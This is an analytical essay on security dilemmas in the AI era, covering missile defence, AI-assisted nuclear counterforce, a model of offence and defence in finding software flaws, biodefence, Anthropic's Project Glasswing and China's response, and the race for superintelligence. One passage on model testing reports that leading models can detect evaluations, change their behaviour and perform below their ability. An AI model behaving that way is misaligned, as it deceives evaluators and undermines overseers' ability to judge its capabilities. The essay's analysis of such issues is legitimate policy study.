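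Such statements are weak evidence of fear. A government loses nothing by making them and can embarrass a rival, and Russia still has its own missile defences around Moscow. The weapons that the two countries build are better evidence, but also hard to interpret. Satellite images revealed large new fields of Chinese missile silos in 2021, so Golden Dome cannot have started China's expansion, though earlier American defences may have encouraged it.

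Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, but they expect that trying to build one will increase the danger. A nuclear arsenal takes years to build, so Russian and Chinese planners must prepare for the shield that might exist by then. The project's very ambitious goal and its budget of hundreds of billions of dollars give them reason to assume the worst. Russia could respond quickly by putting more warheads on its existing missiles, which no treaty now forbids.

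The most disputed part of the plan is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and each satellite is within reach of a given launch site for only a small part of each day. The United States could therefore need thousands of satellites (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). It would also have almost no time to decide whether to fire. Lamb and Grego warn that this would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

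Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to abandon mutual vulnerability. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026), he argues that it cannot work among three nuclear powers, because any two of them together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. He adds that an undefended United States might tempt an adversary to try a carefully limited attack, believing that Washington would not dare to respond. This is the stronger part of his case, since even a modest shield could spoil such an attack. But Peters wants to build new offensive strike options as well as defences, a combination Reagan admitted could look aggressive. If Russia and China respond with more warheads, the American disadvantage against the two combined will not shrink.

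American politics may decide first whether Golden Dome goes ahead. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut the programme's $17 billion request in a draft bill in November 2026. In *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, Waterman (2026) reports that a former Pentagon official doubts the programme will outlast Trump's presidency, partly because of its price and its personal association with him. Industry interests favour continuing it. Twelve contractors have passed the first round of a competition to build the orbiting interceptors, with $3.2 billion in prizes. If Congress cancels the shield, the weapons that rivals have built to defeat it will remain.

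On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. That morning, Trump had said he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, but that the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own in return. He called that "a hard thing" for him to do.

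### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Submarines and mobile launchers can survive a first strike because nobody can find them all at once. AI might find them by combining faint signals from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors, a task known as sensor fusion. It might also help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who worry that AI could neutralise a country's deterrent in either way.

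Modest gains in both the first strike and the shield would multiply. In the earlier example, a tenth of B's 100 missiles survived the first strike and a tenth of those got past the shield, so one arrived on average. If AI halved both fractions to a twentieth, the average would drop to a quarter of a missile. If each missile's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives would rise from 37 to 78 per cent.

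*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer pimpale, argues that AI could make a nuclear counterforce strike practical. The strike would require surveillance satellites, space-based interceptors and more accurate missiles. All of these rely on known technology, but they are currently too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. The argument therefore depends on AI speeding up military research and making large structures in space far cheaper.

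Fearon does not believe that AI will free any country from the threat of retaliation. That would require either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If the attacker were told that the strike had, say, a 78 per cent chance of success, that estimate would come from a model that the attacker could not check. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that sensor fusion, the task of combining data from many sensors to locate the weapons, may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can always make it harder with decoys.

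The attacker might use AI to break into the rival's command network instead. Fearon replies that this would disable the weapons only temporarily, and that a worried state can isolate its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. It could also rely on printed tables of random codes that no hacker can reach.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The rival could add decoys or use missiles that change course at random. If submarines could be tracked in the oceans, it could move its own to a large inland lake such as Baikal. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. Fearon doubts that governments could keep these out when they cannot keep out drugs.

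The two sides disagree mostly about speed, since countermeasures work only if the threatened state can put them in place before the attacker is ready. Fearon has the better argument about large, varied arsenals, because decoys and extra hiding places are cheap compared with thousands of satellites, and the country with better AI also has to build factories and train crews. His argument is weaker for a country with a small or badly protected force. He limits his claim to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared to survive an attack, and some nuclear powers may not be in that position when a rival makes a breakthrough.

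Even if Fearon is right, the countermeasures bring their own dangers, as he acknowledges. A nuclear device hidden near a foreign port would preserve deterrence, but somebody could steal it, lose track of it or set it off without authorization.

### Fear of losing the deterrent, and automated launch

A country's forces can be vulnerable without its leaders knowing, as Jervis thought was true of both superpowers in the 1950s. Leaders can also fear for forces that are fairly safe, and governments act on such fears. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

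AI is likely to add to such worries because it is hard to measure. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's silos from space, but no satellite can show how well a rival's software distinguishes a submarine from background noise. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that even experts often misjudge its abilities. A government that cannot rule out a breakthrough may decide to prepare for one.

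The cheapest preparation, shown in the third row of the table, is to be ready to fire before the enemy's missiles land. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Leaders who expect AI to help an attacker strike faster will want their own AI to read the warning sooner, and they may eventually let it decide whether to fire. Several governments have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, since automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

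They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, which entered service in 1985, as a precedent. By most accounts, once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the crew had lost contact with the high command. One advantage over firing on warning was that leaders could wait to see whether an alarm was real, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died.

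A machine that fired on warning would remove that delay. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and told his superiors the warning was a false alarm.

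## Why is defensive AI hard to tell from offensive AI?

Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI, the distinction Jervis's second variable, distinguishability, describes, because an official watching a rival's AI programme usually doesn't know what the software is for or how much it can do. Petrov, by contrast, knew what a missile was for and what a real attack would look like.

Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI largely because one model can do many jobs. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. A model that checks a bank's software for security holes can also look for them in a foreign power grid. A state that buys long-range bombers reveals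 something about its plans, but training a better model doesn't show how the state plans to use it. The state also can't give up the model's offensive use without losing most of its other uses.

Operators can switch an AI system from defense to offense very quickly, which removes much of the warning that Jervis expected peaceful states to get before an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that running more copies of a program often costs little, and an operator can give those copies new instructions in minutes. Some warning may remain, since breaking into a well-guarded network can still take weeks of preparation.

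Like submarine-hunting software, other kinds of AI are hard to judge from satellite images. A data centre looks the same whether its chips are designing drugs or searching for ways into a rival's networks. Better software also gets more out of the same chips. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, so two sides might go to war, each thinking it had a good chance of winning. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its systems.

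A government could try to reassure its rival by letting outsiders test its models, but tests are better at alarming a rival than at reassuring it. Testers usually score a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The scores are often misleading, partly because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, leading models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A high score on a hacking test shows that the model can hack, but a low score may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or that the model did less than it could.

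Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. A company may hold a model back because it thinks the model is dangerous, but a foreign government cannot easily tell whether the company is being cautious or hiding a weapon. Hatz's review includes studies by Zaidi and Dafoe, who concluded from early nuclear diplomacy that secrecy can destroy the trust that cooperation needs, and by Ord, who described how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. A spy might learn that a secret model exists and even how it works, but would find it harder to learn what its owners will do with it in two years, since they may not have decided.

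Progress in AI may also be sudden. Before 1914, the British could watch German battleships being built for years. Rendall and colleagues warn that if AI begins to speed up its own development, one state could gain a decisive advantage very quickly. A government that expects no time to respond has to prepare earlier and on weaker evidence. In the earlier stag hunt, if being caught unprepared is worth −2 instead of 0, a state must be four-fifths sure that its rival will hold back, up from two-thirds, before it can justify holding back itself.

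### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Offensive and defensive weapons that look alike are less dangerous if the defence has the advantage, so it matters which side AI helps. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the advantage can shift as both sides invest more. Scholars have often treated the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million would need $6 million against $2 million. The ratio would change, however, for a defender building a border wall. Half a wall stops very little because the attacker can go round it, so finishing the wall doubles the cost but much more than doubles the protection.

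Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. The attacker wants "zero days", which are flaws in a program that it knows about and the defender does not. Suppose the program has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker puts in effort A and the defender D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed each of them is (N − D)/N. The table shows the results for a program with ten flaws.

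| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker searches equally hard | Zero days if the attacker searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. If both search equally hard, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws, because the defender fixes more of the ones the attacker finds. Once the defender has found all ten, even an attacker with twice the resources has none left to use.

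The cost of an attack also changes as the defender spends more. An attacker who needs one zero day must spend 1.25 units if the defender spends 2, and 2 units if the defender spends 5, so the defender's three extra units raise the attacker's cost by only 0.75 units. If the defender then goes from 5 units to 8, the attacker must go from 2 to 5, an increase of three units.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that each side finds flaws at a steady rate and that nobody adds new flaws, but they find that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains. In the extreme case, an attacker who searched only as much as the defender would have no zero days. New flaws are a more serious problem, because programmers write new code all the time and the defender wins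 in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them. In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice a hospital may go years without installing the fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, which still seems right for the general case.

The model also shows why a rival cannot easily tell attackers from defenders. Both do the same work until they find a flaw and decide whether to repair it or keep it secret. A hoard of secret flaws is clearly offensive because it depends on surprise, which Jervis took as a mark of offensive weapons, but nobody outside the organisation can see the hoard. Knowing who is searching for flaws may not help either. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* points out that US Cyber Command is responsible for both defending American networks and attacking enemies.

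In missile defence, by contrast, the attacker gains whenever both sides add weapons in equal numbers, because the defender never reaches a point where everything is covered. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, which fires one interceptor at each, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success. On average, one missile gets through. With a hundred missiles and a hundred interceptors, ten get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors without the interceptors getting in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and deal with several attackers in turn.

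### Biodefence

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future research. The defensive advantage they describe looks harder to achieve in biology, because evolution and deliberate engineering can both keep producing new threats. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

Research on countermeasures often requires knowledge of the threat. Scientists who want to test a vaccine against anthrax need anthrax, and those who want to know whether it would work against a modified strain may want to make one. A laboratory that does this work for protection has much of the knowledge that a weapons programme would need, though it may lack the means of mass production and delivery. AI could widen the overlap. Software that predicts how a virus might escape immunity would help people who design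 vaccines, but it could also help someone choose a more dangerous virus. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers by helping states or private groups invent biological weapons. (Some protection, such as better ventilation, works against many germs and threatens nobody.)

This overlap caused much suspicion between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 but kept the defensive research. Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which permits work on dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. Whether such work is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose, but the treaty provided no routine inspections to check this.

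The Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American suspicions of the programme were correct.

Soviet suspicions of an American biological weapons programme were unfounded. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no working weapons programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that accused the United States. As a defector, Alibek had reason to present his own motives favourably. His account helps to explain why Soviet scientists were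 willing to do the work, but it is weaker evidence that fear drove the leaders who ordered it. Those leaders had signed a ban on biological weapons and then broken it on an enormous scale, which fits the deterrence model at least as well as an explanation based on fear.

American biodefence continued to cause suspicion after the Cold War. In 2001 the press revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs, to understand the threat. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it came close to breaking the treaty banning biological weapons, or did break it. That summer the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it thought inspections would put biodefence secrets at risk. American intelligence analysts would probably have been alarmed if another country had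 done the same.

### Was the distinction ever clear?

Madariaga's joke about looking at a weapon from either end suggests that the line between offensive and defensive weapons was never clear, even before AI. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists this among the standard objections to theories built on the offence-defence balance. Other critics say that the balance always favours the defence, or that leaders misjudge it so badly that it cannot explain what they do. At a conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter proposed abandoning the theory because the evidence did not support it.

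In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser judges whether a weapon favors attack by comparing how easy it is to attack when both sides have the weapon with how easy it is when neither does. He thinks critics miss this comparison when they point out that attackers and defenders use the same weapons. In France in 1940, the Germans used tanks to break through, and the French could have used their own to cut off the breakthrough. But an attacker facing fortified lines would have had far less chance if neither army had owned tanks, so on balance tanks helped the attack, even though the defender needed them too.

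This answers Madariaga, but for AI it means that improving a tool can change it from offensive to defensive. In the program with ten flaws, a tool that raises both sides' searches from 2 to 5 increases the expected number of zero days from 1.6 to 2.5, so it is offensive by Glaser's test. An improved version that raises both searches from 5 to 10 eliminates zero days, so it is defensive. Two honest experts could classify the same tool differently because they disagree about how many flaws are left. Glaser shows that the distinction makes sense, but governments may not have the information they need to apply it.

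To tell defensive AI from offensive AI, states also need rivals who are not trying to fool them. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, accepts that the offence-defence balance affects conflict but does not think that recognisably defensive forces guarantee a way out of the security dilemma. Offensive realists, who expect states to seek as much power as they can get, argue that aggressors will hide their plans. An aggressor has less to hide if it can make a defensive AI system offensive by changing the system's instructions.

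Lynn-Jones recommends that scholars stop looking for a single offence-defence balance and accept that there are several. Different uses of AI therefore belong in different parts of Jervis's scheme.

| Domain | Can rivals tell defence from offence? | Who has the advantage? | Jervis's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with many undiscovered flaws | Rarely | Probably the attacker | Doubly dangerous |
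| Software whose defenders find and repair nearly every flaw | Rarely | The defender | A milder security dilemma |
| Biology | Often not | Probably the attacker | Close to doubly dangerous |
| Nuclear forces on hidden submarines | Mostly | The defender, in effect, because retaliation is certain | Doubly stable |
| Nuclear forces on submarines that AI can find | Partly | The attacker | No security dilemma if the hunting equipment is visible, but aggression is possible |

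Biology is close to the worst case but falls short of it, because a state that releases a contagious germ may infect its own people. That gives governments a reason for restraint that a terrorist group might not share. The last row depends on how much submarine hunting needs special ships and sensors. If ordinary satellites and general-purpose models could do most of it, a peaceful state could not visibly abstain, and the doubly dangerous world would describe the situation better.

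Software could move from the first row to the second as searching improves, but things might get worse along the way. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when the attacker has a moderate advantage. They then need large arsenals to deter attack, and the wars that still occur are large. When the attacker's advantage is very large, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

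The two sides are also unlikely to improve at the same pace. If an attacker's search rises from 2 to 5 while the defender's stays at 2, the expected number of zero days rises from 1.6 to 4. It falls to 2.5 if the defender also reaches 5. A country without access to a model such as Claude Mythos therefore has a defensive reason to want its own, even though the model would also improve its ability to attack.

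## How did an American AI programme for cyber defence alarm China?

Governments were breaking into each other's networks to protect themselves long before AI could search for software flaws. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two states that distrust each other will often find this prudent, even when neither wants to harm the other. The state that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder is watching for danger or preparing an attack.

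Buchanan's essay *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, about the book of the same name, explains that an attacker usually needs access to a target's network well in advance to do serious damage. A government that only wants the option of such an attack in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime, whereas an air force can build bombers at home and choose their targets later. According to Defense One (2017), the United States reportedly drew up a plan of this kind, Nitro Zeus, in case nuclear talks with Iran failed. It never carried the plan out.

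Other intrusions are defensive from the start. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. It learned whom they had hit, whom they planned to hit next and what tools they used. Such knowledge makes an attack much easier to stop. But Buchanan points out that attackers have wiped companies' computers with no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. The victim therefore has good reason to be afraid whatever the intruder's purpose, and Buchanan told Defense One that it will "assume the worst".

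The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that this leads to war. In a set of reviews of the book, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), he accepts that states have strong reasons to break into each other's networks, but notes that the victims have usually responded with sanctions or limited covert action, or not at all. He cites war games in which American officials and officers would not use cyberattacks early in a crisis, because they seemed too provocative, or later, because other weapons seemed more effective. Lindsay thinks hacking may even give rivals a way to compete without fighting.

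The record up to 2018 supports Lindsay. However, part of his argument is that attacks take so much skill and planning that even a capable attacker cannot rely on them. AI that makes flaws easy to find would weaken that part.

### Who got Mythos and who did not

In 2026, an American AI programme for cyber defence alarmed China, although it involved no intrusion. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that some of the model's hacking skills had emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. It did not release the model to the public, and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100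 million in free use of its models.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those that Mythos had rated high or critical. They found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

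In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

The programme included no Chinese companies. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security. At a private meeting in Singapore after the launch, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access, and they refused. According to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, the request alarmed the White House, and American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved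 it.

A frightened government might well have asked for the model, since it would have helped China repair its own software. But it could also have helped Chinese hackers, so the American alarm is understandable too.

In June the US government went further and placed two successors, Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, under export controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the move made some foreign governments doubt whether they could depend on the United States. Washington later lifted the controls, but the newest version is still available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

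### The reaction in China

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary from April, describes the mood in China's technology press as closer to grudging respect than alarm. One outlet published a defence of Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. An anonymous security researcher thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first. A more cynical writer imagined Anthropic selling "protection" to companies that shared its values.

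Chinese banks, hospitals and government offices run much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Glasswing's members could learn about those flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies had to find them unaided and would stay exposed for longer. The analysts also expected China to face more capable attacks as models like Mythos spread.

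On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented its answer at a conference in Beijing. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes two systems, Tulongfeng, which searches for flaws, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. Zhou warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could examine China's critical systems with models like Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. He admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, a gap 360 tried to close by combining them with its own security data and automated tools. Zhou also described AI that finds flaws as a strategic asset for both defence and attack, which gave Washington little reason to see Tulongfeng as purely defensive.

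Zhou then launched Rock Shield, an alliance that gives Chinese technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure priority access to both systems. *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes him as saying that America was using Glasswing to protect its infrastructure and that China needed a similar arrangement.

In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were worried too. They saw models such as Mythos as potential offensive weapons. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reports that they also asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* adds that they were drafting sanctions and other penalties in case Washington acted first. These would have had little effect on Anthropic, since it does not operate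 in China.

At the end of August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called for all countries in the talks to jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Deccan Chronicle reports that the account also portrayed American policy as an attempt to contain China's technological rise.

Two weeks later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing danger to China's infrastructure. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

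Some of these statements are better evidence of fear than others. Zhou sells security software, so he profits when Chinese companies feel exposed. Chen was writing for publication shortly before a summit, and the first danger he listed was to the Communist Party's political security. The worries Bloomberg described were private, so they were less likely to be a show for the public. But its unnamed sources may have wanted to pressure Washington before the talks.

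### How good were the tools?

The company 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos*, also found it unclear how anyone could check them. Zhou said that Microsoft had acknowledged old flaws that the system found in Windows, Office and Excel. If so, Tulongfeng can find real flaws in widely used software, but this does not show that it matches Mythos.

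The American security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic expects people to take its figures on trust. Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records and found that one page showed 421 repaired flaws and another only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51 per cent.

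Garrity's evidence shows that Anthropic's early totals overstated the danger, but Schneier's claim about the model itself is harder to accept. According to Anthropic, Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

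Chinese officials could not run such tests themselves, so they had to judge Mythos mainly by what Anthropic and its partners published. Anthropic had reasons to stress the model's power, because it wanted companies to make repairs quickly and was also selling access. Any exaggeration meant to attract customers could alarm Chinese officials as much as an accurate warning.

### Was this a spiral?

360 had started work on Tulongfeng long before April, although it looks like a direct response to Mythos because Zhou called it China's version of the American model. According to *让Agent挖漏洞* ("Letting agents hunt for flaws"; 李, 2026), Tulongfeng came out of two years of research that the company had treated as a priority. Mythos may have led 360 to work faster or announce its results sooner, but no public evidence shows this.

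The Rock Shield alliance is more plausibly a response, because Zhou justified it by pointing to Glasswing. The request for access in Singapore and the draft sanctions also came after the launch. None of these is a new weapon, and Beijing had drafted the sanctions for use only if Washington moved first.

American fears also predated Glasswing and had some basis. In February 2024, US agencies warned that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications providers. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies believed that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, which Beijing denied.

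In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Martin also describes leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. According to Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026), Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing at the September summit.

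Volt Typhoon fits Buchanan's argument closely. China may have wanted a weapon to use in a war of its own choosing, or a means of retaliation if the United States attacked first. The agencies that found the hackers could see which systems they had access to, but not whether China intended to use that access to start a war or to retaliate. American hackers had also been inside Chinese computers, so neither government had much reason to trust the other at the start of 2026.

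Almost any government that feared cyberattacks would want software that finds flaws, and so would a government that planned to carry them out. In Kydd's model of the spiral, an observer who understood this would barely change its estimate of the other side's aims after seeing either Mythos or Tulongfeng. Chinese officials who take Glasswing as proof of hostility, and Americans who take Tulongfeng the same way, are therefore making the mistake that Jervis described.

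On this evidence, Glasswing created a security dilemma, because a programme that Anthropic set up for defence made Chinese officials feel less safe. The evidence for a spiral is much weaker, because the Chinese steps that clearly followed Glasswing were mostly speeches, an alliance and penalties that Beijing had not imposed when Bloomberg described them.

### Did the repairs protect China too?

A repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it, unlike a missile shield, which protects only the country it covers. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that Claude models have found in Linux, the encryption software OpenSSL and nginx, which runs many of the world's websites. Organisations in China use these programs too, and they can install the repairs without Anthropic's permission.

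IDC's analysts were therefore too pessimistic about open-source software. Their case about timing was stronger, because Glasswing's members learn about flaws in their own products before anyone else. They were also right to worry about software written in China. Rock Shield's first members include UnionTech and Kylin, which make Chinese operating systems based on Linux. Both benefit when someone fixes a flaw in Linux, but neither can use Mythos to check the code it has added. As China replaces foreign software with its own, it will gain less from Glasswing.

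Reporting flaws may also reassure other states. According to *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a summary of his book, Buchanan suggests that states disclose zero days so that the flaws can be repaired. This is a costly signal, which a benign actor can accept but an aggressive one would avoid because it would lose the use of the flaw.

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. It publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Once it releases the details of a flaw, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

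The ledger cannot settle Beijing's main worry. It had 7,349 entries in November, but Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Many of the other 30,000 or so may be false alarms, and Anthropic says the backlog exists because human review takes time. Chinese officials cannot confirm this or find out whether an American intelligence agency has seen the full list. The signal also comes from a company, and the US government has made no matching promise about the flaws its own agencies find.

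### Have defenders or attackers gained?

Finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, it knew of repairs to only 629, about one in eight. It cannot see every repair, and maintainers had not had long to deal with the latest reports. But in May, several volunteer maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, if each side found two and the defender repaired the two it found, the attacker could expect to have 1.6 zero days. If AI let both sides find all ten, a defender that repaired every flaw would be completely safe, but one that repaired only one in eight would leave the attacker with nearly nine zero days. The defender would have to repair 84 per cent of the flaws just to be as safe as it was before either side had AI.

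This is the best argument for keeping Mythos away from attackers while repairs catch up. It also explains why Glasswing was almost bound to worry China. Anthropic could not withhold the model from everyone who might misuse it and also give it to China, whose hackers had already misused Claude.

Some defenders repair flaws much faster than others. Anthropic says businesses used one of its publicly available models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were working on their own code. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6*, Nye summarises Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance between attack and defence depends on who is fighting whom. A bank with its own engineers may therefore become safer while a small hospital becomes more exposed.

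The number of attacks did not rise immediately. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a comparable increase in attacks.

That comparison covers only the first five months after the launch, too short to show which side will gain in the long run. Keeping the best model private does not stop attackers from finding new flaws with less capable ones. In September, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero days in a major security product. It identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

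More attacks by criminals and students could also make governments more suspicious of each other. Nina Kollars argues in the same roundtable that victims often cannot tell whether a state ordered an attack, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. Nye notes that some Chinese hackers worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening.

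## Is the race to build superintelligence first a security dilemma?

Project Glasswing gave American defenders a head start of some months in one skill. Several leaders and former staff of American AI companies want a much longer lead in every skill, and they also justify it as protection. Their goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. They fear that whoever builds it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, would match capable humans at most such work.

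### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for building superintelligence first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also wanted the lead for safety. A country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to work more slowly and carefully, but one level with its rival may feel that it cannot.

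That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

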